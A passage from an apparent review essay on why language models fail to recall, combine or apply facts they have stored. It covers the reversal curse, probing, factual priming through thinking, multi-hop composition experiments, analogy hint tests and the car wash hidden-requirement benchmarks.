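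Questions can also depart from the training text by reversing it, giving the end of the original sentence and asking for its beginning. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) first drew wide attention to this problem in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. When the training sentences put the description first, the model gave the correct name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the correct description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, the model failed in the opposite direction, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Adding paraphrases and using other models did not help.

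"The Reversal Curse" argues that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A". A similar pattern appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

Calderon and colleagues think the problem is recall. When they offered four possible answers, reversed questions were no harder than ordinary ones, and for 9 of the 13 models they were easier. On this view, a model that can pick out Oasis must already connect the club with the band, but fails to produce the name unaided. Thinking also cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

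The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model could answer correctly without having stored the fact in reverse. If "Oasis" is among the options, the model can check where Oasis first played, which is the direction it learned, and then check the other options in the same way. A model that thinks before answering could also do this by proposing bands and checking each one.

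Experiments that control the training text also favour the older reading, at least for facts that appear in that text in only one order. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in blanked-out parts of sentences, which sometimes required predicting the beginning of a sentence from its end. This raised accuracy on reversed facts about the invented celebrities from near zero to 86% for one model and 45% for another. When the researchers never blanked out the thing named first, accuracy fell to 0%. Even in the successful models, a fact and its reverse produced very different internal activity, as if the model had stored two separate facts. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also traces the problem to the order of the text, and reports that training on both orders largely removes it.

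The two readings may apply to different facts. The web states many real facts in both orders, so GPT-5 could have stored both and have trouble recalling one. It may not have stored the reverse of an obscure fact at all. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few things come up very often and most come up rarely. Even trillions of words will therefore contain many facts that appear only a few times, some of them in only one order.

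This affects how to read WikiProfile, because both of its encoding tasks ask for the item that comes later in the text. Neither task shows that the model has stored the fact in reverse, so GPT-5's 17% failure rate is a safer estimate of failed recall than the 35%. The word "stored" may also be too simple, because *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that different weights support the same fact in different tasks.

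### How small a cue is enough?

Researchers can also look for a fact in the model's internal activity. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to judge from this activity whether a proposed answer was correct. They then ranked answers by the probe's scores and by the model's output probabilities. For each method, they measured the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one ranked higher.

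One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and the model Gemma 2 9B was far more likely to generate "BMW" than any correct answer. Ranking answers by the model's probability of generating them put the correct one higher in 3 of 8 pairs, while the probe got all 8 right.

Over about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe scored on average 40% higher than the best method based on outputs, with the advantage ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For about 7% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. The models were fairly small. The correct answer was also among those the probe was given to rank, so the result concerns recognition more than recall. It still suggests a limit on reinforcement learning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports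 that this training can turn rare correct answers into reliable ones, but the model has to produce them occasionally to begin with.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested how little help a model needs to produce the answer itself. Models write in *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The researchers gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them finish. They counted only answers of at least two tokens, so that the cue was never the whole answer.

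The single token corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors on English questions. The figure was at least 40% for all but the three weakest models, and it did not fall as the models grew larger. A random token made every model worse, by about 23 percentage points on average, so the benefit did not come from merely starting the answer.

This cue isn't fair by the standard used for hints in human experiments, though, because someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may well guess Paris on hearing that it starts with P. To separate recognition from guessing, Sok and colleagues gave four models both the correct first token and a wrong one that fit the same kind of answer and to which the model had given about the same probability. For the Olympic question, the wrong token might be the L of London. The models usually followed either cue, but they continued more confidently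 from the correct one in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

The difference is real but modest. The cue probably corrected some errors by aiding recall and others through lucky guesses, so the 22 to 49% is best treated as an upper limit on how much a first token helps recall. Attempts without any cue give some further evidence that some of these errors were failures of recall. Given 16 tries with written reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors.

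The models could not find the right first character on their own. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and pick the answer with the highest confidence, it improved little, because that was usually its original wrong answer. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) extends this kind of test from facts to ordinary words that a model fails to name.

### Why thinking helps when there is nothing to work out

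Thinking can help a model recall facts it already stores, even for simple questions such as where Oasis first played. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models with thinking on and off, so the stored knowledge was the same in both conditions. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured how often at least one was correct. Thinking raised this rate for every model, in some cases nearly doubling it. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit detectably more than simple ones, although the set contained few multi-step questions.

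One possible explanation is extra computation. A model does a fixed amount of processing for each token, so it does more processing before the answer when the preceding text is longer. To test this, the researchers replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another.

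To test whether the model simply does better in thinking mode, whatever the text contains, a further condition used the sentence "Let me think." only once. This helped less than repeating it, which suggests that length is part of the cause. When asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without thinking and was also wrong after one "Let me think." It gave the correct year, 2018, after many repetitions.

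On one question set, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined. With real thinking, single-attempt accuracy was 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller versions of the two sets, so filler alone seems to account for most of the gain on a first attempt. But over many attempts, filler never matched real thinking, so the content of the thinking must matter too.

The thinking often listed facts related to the question but seldom contained a chain of reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues proposed that recalling one fact makes a neighbouring fact easier to recall, which they call *factual priming*. They extracted the facts from the thinking, removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking off. The model did much better than it did with meaningless text of similar length, and recovered most of the benefit of thinking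 across repeated attempts. The list still helped when they removed every fact that mentioned the answer.

For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking turned off, the model answered Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off again and gave the model that list without the entry identifying the tenth king, and it still answered Birendra. When they replaced the list with meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king.

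The same process can also lead to a wrong answer, because an invented fact in the model's thinking influences what comes next just as a true one does. If the model left one of the first ten kings off its list, for example, the eleventh would appear in tenth place. The researchers gave the same model web search and had it check each fact in the thinking separately. On one set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

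Hard questions probably produce both more invented facts and more wrong answers, which would exaggerate these differences. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, a smaller difference remained. Even this doesn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, since an attempt that has already gone wrong may produce both. Keeping only the attempts whose facts were all true raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% and from 56.9% to 59.8%. This gain is useful, but it requires web search to check the facts.

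Training also seems to matter. In the WikiProfile results, models trained to think gave correct answers more consistently with thinking on. The Gemma models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, became more likely to get an answer right at least once in eight attempts but less likely to get it right nearly every time. Asking for reasoning without training for it may add variety to a model's answers without making its recall dependable, though the two groups of models also differ in other ways.

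### The question still asks for the fact

The question in each of these experiments specifies which fact the model should look for. A question about the first band to play at the Boardwalk may be a poor cue for recalling Oasis, but it makes clear that the answer is a band and that the club is relevant. Thinking benefits from the same guidance, as when the model listed the kings of Nepal because the question was about one of them.

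Suppose instead that a user asks for a day's walk around Manchester for a visitor who loves Oasis. A good answer might include the site of the Boardwalk, the club where the band played its first gig, but the request doesn't mention that gig. A model could pass all four WikiProfile questions and still leave the club out. Failed recall is therefore only the first form of inertness. A model that recalls more facts on request has more to use, but it may still not use them unprompted.

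## Facts that are memorised but cannot be combined

A model that recalls a fact perfectly may still be unable to do more than repeat it. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) showed this with small models trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. One biography describes Anya Briar Forger, who was born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton and studied communications. Because the people are fictional, the models could not have learned facts about them elsewhere.

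### Knowing a birthday and using it

Each person had five biographies, which gave the same facts in different words and in a different order. Models trained on these gave nearly every birth date correctly when asked. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions that needed one small operation on a fact, such as whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. Other questions compared two people's birth months, or the arbitrary "luckiness" scores from 0 to 99 that the researchers had given to their university subjects. The fine-tuning used questions about as many as 50,000 people. The test used the other 50,000, whose biographies were in the training data but who did not appear in the fine-tuning questions.

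Some models were trained only on examples with immediate answers. For others, about half the training examples included the fact before the answer, such as "October" before "Yes". The table shows accuracy with the largest training set.

| Question | Guessing | Answering immediately | Writing the fact out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Which of two people has the later birth month? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
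| Which of two people has the luckier subject? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier is one subject than the other? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The right-hand column shows that the models had stored the facts and that the examples were enough to teach the operation, but the models could not apply it to a fact they hadn't written down. Even on the easiest question, whether a month is even, immediate answers were right only 76% of the time after examples about 10,000 people, although there are only twelve months to sort. Practice at writing the fact out barely improved immediate answers, which stayed at 55% on comparing subjects. Extra training at stating the facts also made almost no difference.

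GPT-4 behaved similarly with real people. It gave the right date of birth for 99% of 4,779 celebrities, but its yes-or-no answers about whether they were born in an even-numbered month were right 50.7% of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), a shorter conference version of *Physics of Language Models*, added examples from October 2024 of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B failing in the same way. It suggested that the limitation may be inherent in generative language models and hard to overcome by making them larger.

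### The Knowing-Using Gap

Many questions can only be answered by combining two facts. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied how models fail on such questions even after memorising the facts, and called this failure the *Knowing-Using Gap*. They fine-tuned Qwen and LLaMA models with 1 to 8 billion weights on facts from a biomedical database and an academic one. Before this training, the models correctly answered at most 6% of questions about those facts.

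The gap has two measures, one of accuracy and one of time:

$$\Delta A = A_{\text{mem}} - A_{\text{use}}, \qquad \Delta T = T_{\text{use}} - T_{\text{mem}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{mem}}$ is the model's accuracy at the end of training when asked for the facts themselves, and $A_{\text{use}}$ is its accuracy on questions that require them. $T_{\text{mem}}$ is the first epoch (pass through the training data) at which the model can state all the facts a question requires. $T_{\text{use}}$ is the first epoch from which it answers the question correctly ten times in a row.

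A *chaining* question uses the answer to one fact to look up another. For example, the model learns that the embryo expresses the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question is which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo. The model is never trained on questions of this form, but the wording names both relations, so the model doesn't have to identify for itself which facts it needs. The question is odd as biology because an embryo expresses thousands of genes, and a correct drug missing from the dataset's answers would count as wrong.

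The other kind, *intersection*, is about what two things have in common. For example, the model learns that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and that it carries propiolactone, along with distracting facts such as that acitretin can cause tinnitus. It must then name the protein that carries both drugs. It could do this by remembering only one of the two facts, so high scores on intersection are weak evidence that a model can combine knowledge.

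Dai and colleagues measured the lag by training a fresh copy of the model on the facts behind each question. With a common low-compute form of fine-tuning, Qwen-2.5-3B took an average of 10.9 epochs to memorise the facts and 16.9 to answer the chaining question reliably. The average lag of 6 epochs excludes runs that never became reliable. The model got only 32% of the chaining questions right at the end of training, so for most of them the full length of the lag is unknown.

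Learning many facts at once made the problem worse. With anything from 100 to 10,000 facts, the same model memorised nearly all of them but answered no more than 18% of chaining questions. Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights did about equally badly.

### Moving an internal state between layers

Dai and colleagues intervened inside the models to find out where the process fails. A *transformer*, the usual design for a language model, passes text through a stack of layers. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers, the token's *internal state*, which the layers update in a fixed order. Information from a late layer therefore cannot reach an earlier one until the model writes a token and reads it back.

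The researchers' method, *self-patching*, gets round this order. For the embryo question it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the question and save its internal state at the word "embryo" after one layer, say the 27th.
2. Run the same question again, but overwrite the state at "embryo" after another layer, say the 18th, with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run normally and check whether the model now answers "mecasermin".
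4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

Both runs use the same weights and question, so the saved state contains only what the model computed itself, and nobody inserts IGFBP3 or mecasermin. If the right answer appears, the model already had the information it needed but failed to use it in the ordinary run.

Qwen-2.5-7B, after training on 1,000 biomedical facts, scored 0.996 on the facts themselves and 0.124 on chaining questions. Its accuracy gap was therefore

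$$\Delta A = 0.996 - 0.124 = 0.872.$$

Its chaining accuracy rose to 0.504 with the best relocation for each question, closing about 44% of the gap. In a set of 500 questions, that is 252 correct answers instead of 62.

The 0.504 is an upper bound on what relocation could achieve in practice, because the researchers counted a question as recovered if any pair of layers produced the right answer. Someone who didn't know the answer could not tell which pair to choose. Some pairs could also produce the right answer by luck, since there are so many to try. Qwen-2.5-3B, for example, has 36 layers, which allow 1,296 combinations per question.

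As a check, Dai and colleagues inserted the state of an unrelated entity from another question, which raised the 7B model's chaining accuracy only to 0.194. However, they tried the unrelated state once per layer rather than once per pair, so it had far fewer chances to succeed. A comparison of different words in the question is more convincing. In about 500 runs where the model had memorised the facts but never learned to combine them, relocating the state at the entity's name had an average success rate of 0.64, compared with 0.14 at a random position.

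Asking the model to reason in two written steps, which does not require knowing the right answer, also helped. It raised the 7B model's score from 0.124 to 0.390, much of the gain from the best relocation.

### Is the fact in the wrong place?

Dai and colleagues attribute the gap to *knowledge-circuit misalignment*. They hypothesise that fine-tuning stores a new fact in layers where it is easy to recall, often very early or very late ones, while the computation that combines facts happens in the middle layers and doesn't read the fact from where it is stored. Once the model answers its training questions correctly, its error is close to zero, so further training does little to move the fact.

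The timing of the effect supports this, since the information seems to have been available before the model could use it. Among 43 Qwen runs that eventually learned to answer the chaining question, some relocation already gave the right answer in 63% when the model had just memorised the facts. The model answered correctly unaided in 5% of the runs at that point.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (*Hopping Too Late*, 2024) had earlier moved states from later layers to earlier ones in models that had learned their facts during original training. In one question, the model had to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". They excluded questions that a model could answer without the song title or the word "performer", since those don't require two steps. When a model answered correctly, its early layers identified John Lennon as the performer, and later layers then produced Yoko Ono.

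Biran and colleagues examined failures on questions for which the model could state both facts separately. Moving a state back to an earlier layer corrected between 32% and 66% of these failures, again counting a question if any pair of layers worked. They attribute the failures to the model identifying Lennon too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact about his marriage. In four of the six models, the name emerged later on average in failed cases than in successful ones, though in one of the four the difference was only a fraction of a layer.

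On this account, the model needs the fact about Lennon's marriage in its early layers to answer a direct question about him, and perhaps a second copy in its late layers to answer the question about "Imagine". Training on separate facts does not reward storing the second copy. Moving the state back helps because it lets the model use the first copy. But the account doesn't explain why moving an early state forward into the middle layers also helped in Dai and colleagues' experiments, since this skips layers instead of giving the model more of them.

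The location of the facts does not seem to be the whole problem. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether storing facts in the right order would let Llama 3 8B combine them. They taught it invented facts about married couples and birthplaces, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked for the birthplace of Russ's spouse. In one version, they let only the first dozen layers learn the marriages and only the next dozen learn the birthplaces. Accuracy stayed around chance when the model had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

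That is good evidence against an explanation based on location alone, although training in stages also weakened the model's recall of single facts. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the form of the information matters too. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns who Russ's spouse is, but it reads "Hay" as an input when it learns Hay's birthplace. The internal state that leads the model to output a name may be quite different from the one it needs to look up facts about that person. Writing the name down solves this, because the model then reads it as ordinary text.

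### Too few examples that combine facts?

A rival explanation is that models seldom see facts combined in training. Karmim, Martí and colleagues tested this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), using biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. After training on single facts, small models answered 97% of direct questions but only about 1% of questions that required combining facts, such as when someone's closest friend was born.

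The researchers then added texts that combined facts about some of the people. With the best mixture, accuracy on two-step questions about those people reached 76%, including people who had not appeared in the practice questions. For people who had never appeared in a combined text, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2% under every mixture. The models may have memorised some of the correct answers, since the added texts had already combined facts about the same people. They seem to have learned about individuals without acquiring a general ability to combine facts.

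*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* narrows down what training examples must contain for a model to combine two facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on 40,000 abstract facts, used most of them in two-step examples, and kept 5% out of all such examples. A comparable two-step question is who married the performer of "Imagine", which requires knowing that Lennon performed the song and whom he married. The models learned to answer such questions when the second fact had appeared as the last step of other two-step questions, even if the first had appeared only as a plain statement. When the second fact had appeared only as a plain statement, they kept failing however long they trained.

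According to Zhang and colleagues, the lower layers have already found the answer to a direct question, and the upper layers only turn it into a word. For a two-step question, the upper layers have to look up another fact, and they never learn to do this with a fact that appears only on its own in training. When the researchers trained the upper layers further on single facts, presented as internal states instead of words, the models improved on the questions they had failed. This training included no examples that combined those facts, so a lack of such examples can't be the whole cause of the failures.

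The same result may help explain a difference that Balesni and colleagues left unexplained. Their models failed when both facts were invented. But they also taught Llama 3 8B facts that linked invented people to real things, such as a favourite programming language, and then asked about those things, for instance when the language was released. The model answered about 20% of these questions correctly, averaged over 17 sets of facts. Its original training may well have taught it to use facts about real things as a second step, whereas it had never used the birthplaces of the fictional characters in the test this way.

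Changing the model's design also helps. In a *looped* transformer, the text passes through the same layers twice, so facts stored for the first step are available again for the second. Zhang and colleagues' looped GPT-style models answered 84 to 97% of the kinds of abstract question that ordinary models had failed, and 66 to 79% when the questions used real facts in ordinary language. Looped Llama-style models did somewhat worse, with 54 to 83% on the abstract questions and 62 to 74% on those with real facts. The models still trained on many examples that combined facts, but these examples did not cover every fact.

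Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a looped model failed almost completely when it had only two to four combined examples for each single fact. They did better with three designs that pass the intermediate answer to the second round in the same form as an ordinary input word. Two of these reached almost perfect accuracy when training scored only the final answer. When the models were trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, the most successful design peaked at 78% on average and then got worse, ending between 14% and 86% in different runs. During the decline it could still recall both facts, but it was losing the ability to combine them.

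### Training the middle layers to match later ones

Dai and colleagues turned their explanation into a training method, *layer-wise representation self-distillation*. While the model learns single facts, the method pushes its middle-layer state for an entity to resemble its own later-layer state. The quantity that training reduces is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{i \in T} \frac{\lVert h_i^{\text{mid}} - \operatorname{sg}(h_i^{\text{late}}) \rVert^2}{\lVert h_i^{\text{late}} \rVert^2}.$$

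The first term is the ordinary error on the answer. In the second, $T$ is the set of tokens that make up the entity's name, and $h_i^{\text{mid}}$ and $h_i^{\text{late}}$ are the internal states of token $i$ halfway and three-quarters of the way through the model's layers. The fraction measures how far apart the two states are, relative to the size of the later one. With $\operatorname{sg}$, training treats the later state as a fixed target, so only the middle state moves towards it. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

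The method never shows the model a two-step question and needs no intervention after training. Accuracy on chaining questions with $\lambda = 1$ was as follows.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

All four models improved in each of three repeated runs, with little effect on memorisation. The gains are small in absolute terms, and even the best model fails on more than four questions in five. In a separate test, an ordinarily fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B scored about 29% when asked to reason in writing.

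It's also unclear why the method works. In pilot runs on Qwen2.5-3B, pulling the state at layer 11 towards the one at layer 18 raised accuracy from 10.2% to 15.3%. Pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 worked about as well, at 15.9%. If the benefit came only from making information from later layers available earlier, the reverse direction should not have helped. Making the states at different layers more alike may itself help by letting the model treat an intermediate answer more like something it has read. Looped models may benefit for the same reason.

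### What larger models can do

Most of these experiments tested models with no more than 8 billion weights on facts that the researchers had invented or added by fine-tuning, so they don't show that large models have the same trouble with facts from their original training. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested larger models on real facts, with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. The models had to answer without writing any steps. GPT-4 got 9.7% of such two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%.

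Opus and Gemini achieved these figures with the help of filler text that counted from 1 to 300 before they answered. The filler resembles the repeated "Let me think." that improved recall in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46%. The Gemini scores are also less certain because users can't switch off its thinking. The test counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but some reasoning may have been hidden.

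These results count against the idea that the limitation is inherent in language models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also correctly added uranium's atomic number to the mathematician Euler's age at death in all 128 attempts, without writing anything down. But a model can recall those two facts independently, and models generally did better on sums than on chains, where they must find one fact before they can look up the next. Familiarity also matters, since Opus 4's accuracy on two-step questions rose from 31% to 52% when the facts were better known.

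The results do not show that larger models overcome this problem. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell to 34% on three-step questions, and every model tested was at or near chance on four-step questions. A later paper in Allen-Zhu's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), found that two-step reasoning without written steps barely emerged even in its largest runs, which trained models with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens.

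It is also unknown whether self-patching would fix as many failures in the largest models, or whether self-distillation would help those models. Balesni and colleagues caution that a model can succeed on real facts by remembering a combination that appeared in its training text, and may fail on invented facts because of the artificial way it learned them. Their models could combine two invented facts without writing out the steps when both had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

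## Failing to notice that known information applies

In the experiments on combining facts, the question specified which facts the model needed. Ordinary requests are seldom this explicit, and a model that can recall and combine facts may still fail to notice that one of them applies. Gick and Holyoak's hint experiment can detect this failure in models as well as in people.

### The fortress story in a prompt

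Webb, Holyoak and Lu repeated the fortress experiment on GPT-3 in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Given only the tumour problem, GPT-3 recommended brachytherapy, in which a doctor places a radioactive source in or near the tumour. After the fortress story, it proposed several weak rays from different directions and could explain that the rays corresponded to the general's army. When the prompt also contained two unrelated stories, GPT-3 recommended brachytherapy again. It returned to the converging rays when prompted to consider the earlier stories.

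The 1980 undergraduates behaved similarly, but the evidence from GPT-3 is weak. The researchers describe this test as preliminary and qualitative, and they print only one response per condition, so there are no success rates to calculate a hint gap from. Brachytherapy is also a real cancer treatment, so although it avoids the puzzle of how to aim the rays, GPT-3 could give it as a reasonable answer without the story.

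The puzzle was probably in GPT-3's training data, since the model could name the year and journal of the 1980 paper. Webb and his colleagues found no sign that it had memorised the analogy, and it also succeeded with less famous stories, including the one about the lightbulb and the lasers. Memorisation might explain why GPT-3 succeeded after a story, but it doesn't easily explain why it failed when the story was mixed with distracting ones, because a model that had memorised the answer shouldn't have needed a story.

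The stories were in GPT-3's prompt, so the experiment tests only whether a model notices that a nearby passage is relevant. Finding relevant information among everything it learned in training is presumably harder.

No hint could fix GPT-3's failure on another puzzle from the same paper. GPT-3 read a story about a genie who moved jewels between bottles, then had to move gumballs to a bowl that was out of reach, using objects such as a cardboard tube and a walking cane. When asked, it correctly matched the parts of the story to the parts of the task, but most of its plans still made no mechanical sense.

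### Two stories and two problems

Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz made the task harder in *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* by giving 199 business students and GPT-4 two stories, each useful for a different problem. One was the tumour problem with its solution. The other was about shipwrecked sailors who believed that dolphins had rescued them by pushing them towards land. Biologists later found that dolphins push people in all directions, and only the sailors pushed towards an island survived to report it. The sailors' belief is an example of *survivorship bias*, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that remain.

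Each student or run of GPT-4 then received one business problem. In the factory problem, a coastal factory needs a steady volume of supplies, but neither road nor rail can carry all of it. The intended answer, as in the tumour story, is to split the supplies between routes that meet at the factory. In the personnel problem, a company tries out a training programme on volunteers, who may leave at any point. Those who finish become 23% more productive, but when the company makes the programme compulsory, productivity falls by 8%. The intended explanation is that the volunteers the training didn't suit had dropped out of the trial.

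The hint stated that one of the earlier stories could help, without identifying it. The table shows how often people and GPT-4 produced the intended answer.

| Problem | Students, no hint | Students, hint | GPT-4, no hint | GPT-4, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 6.3% | 8.7% | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Personnel | 20.3% | 37% | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

GPT-4's hint gap was therefore 0.93 (14/15) on the factory problem and 0.07 on the personnel problem. The students' gaps were 0.02 and 0.17. Students who had the hint still scored low, which suggests that many of them could not have solved the factory problem even with the right story in mind, and that noticing that it applied was not their only difficulty.

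GPT-4 may not have needed the dolphin story to solve the personnel problem. Survivorship bias is a standard topic in statistics and business, and a volunteer programme with dropouts is close to a textbook example. In its 30 runs without a hint, GPT-4 never named either story when asked which one it had used. The study had no group that saw the problems without the stories, so it cannot show how often GPT-4 would have succeeded without them.

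The hint also made GPT-4 much worse at telling relevant stories from irrelevant ones. With the hint, it claimed to have used the tumour story in all 15 runs of the factory problem, where the story fits, and in 14 of 15 runs of the personnel problem, where it doesn't. It claimed to have used the dolphin story in every run of both problems. Some of its false matches were based on surface features, such as linking the dolphins to a factory near a port because both involve the sea. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 treated the stories as something it was supposed to use because they were there.

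The paper's data only partly support its description of the students as precise but hesitant. *Precision* is the share of claimed uses that were correct. The text reports perfect precision on the tumour story without a hint, but the paper's counts are three correct claims and four incorrect ones, a precision of 0.43. The students had perfect precision only on the dolphin story, where all 13 claims were correct.

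This was GPT-4 as of September 2024, which is now old. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) ran a hint test on newer models working as *agents*, which carry out a task over many steps and keep notes for later. The test was meant to show whether agents organise their notes badly because they can't do better or because they don't recognise that the task calls for it. When a prompt described a suitable structure chosen by a person, the agents performed better but still made many errors. The paper treats such an improvement as a sign that the model already knew how to organise the notes. That gives the model too much credit, because the hint told it which structure to use.

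### Walking to the car wash

A simpler test uses knowledge that nobody needs to give the model. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The car's presence is a *hidden requirement*, a condition that the answer must meet but the question doesn't state. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

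Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a company blog post from the same month, reports that 42 of the 53 chose walking on a single try. When the company repeated the question, only five were right every time. One answer reproduced in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) recommends walking unless there is a reason to drive, such as trouble with walking, and doesn't mention the car's location. In other cases a model mentions the problem but still recommends walking, which is a failure to act on the problem rather than to notice it.

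Opper also put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving, which is far better than most of the models did. Some of the others may have answered carelessly. Some may have assumed that walking was a real option because the question offered it, perhaps picturing a car already at the car wash. The question illustrates the problem well, but one question with an odd premise is weak evidence about how often models overlook requirements in general.

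*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) widened the test to 100 questions in 20 categories, with each category built around a different trap. In one question, a person whose internet connection is down asks whether to google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3% right. The eight models averaged 40% in the category that resembles the car wash question, where a typical question is whether to walk or sail to a dock to have a boat repaired. For the two models tested with and without thinking, it added about 3 percentage points overall but lowered the score in some categories.

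Tang argues that the models know a car must be present for a wash or a repair but fail to activate this knowledge. That seems likely, but *BrainBench* does not test it, because it neither asks the models about the knowledge directly nor gives them a hint. The category scores are also rough, since each category has only five questions. The paper describes ten runs per question, but its total of 300 responses per model implies only three. It has no formal human baseline, so its claim that people find the questions trivial is untested, and the 71.5% human score on the car wash question gives some reason to doubt it.

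### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model that answers the car wash question correctly may have noticed that the car has to be there, or it may favour driving whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive. To tell these apart, *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) pairs each question with a version in which the requirement doesn't apply. For example, someone who wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can leave the car at home. A model that has understood the requirement should switch to walking in this version, unlike one that always prefers driving.

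Their main set, CORE-100, contains 100 scenarios, each in two versions that differ by one small edit. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, which is light enough to carry. Five people judged each version. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action in both versions and two other checkers agreed that only the intended fact had changed. The car wash scenario failed validation, even after a rewrite.

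The researchers then measured *selectivity*, how much more often a model acts on a requirement when it applies than when it does not:

$$S = P(\text{act on it} \mid \text{it applies}) - P(\text{act on it} \mid \text{it does not apply}).$$

A perfectly selective model scores 1. A model that always drives scores 0, as does one that always walks. For Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, the results were

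$$S_{\text{Opus}} = 1.000 - 0.184 = 0.816, \qquad S_{\text{R1}} = 0.964 - 0.121 = 0.843.$$

Opus never missed a requirement in CORE-100 and had the highest ordinary accuracy of the ten models tested, but in 18% of trials it acted on requirements that weren't there, an error called *over-application*. DeepSeek R1 missed a few requirements but over-applied less often, so it scored slightly higher when both kinds of error were counted. The uncertainty in the two scores is large enough that their order could be due to chance.

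The table shows six of the ten models. The last column gives accuracy on scenarios of the car wash type, in which an object has to be present.

| Model | Acts when the requirement applies | Acts when it does not | Selectivity | Accuracy when an object must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 | 100% |
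| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 | 28% |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 | not reported |

Over-application ranged from 12 to 39% across the ten models, compared with 10% for people. The human figures are somewhat biased in people's favour, because the researchers used the same people's judgements to decide which scenarios to keep. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the people.

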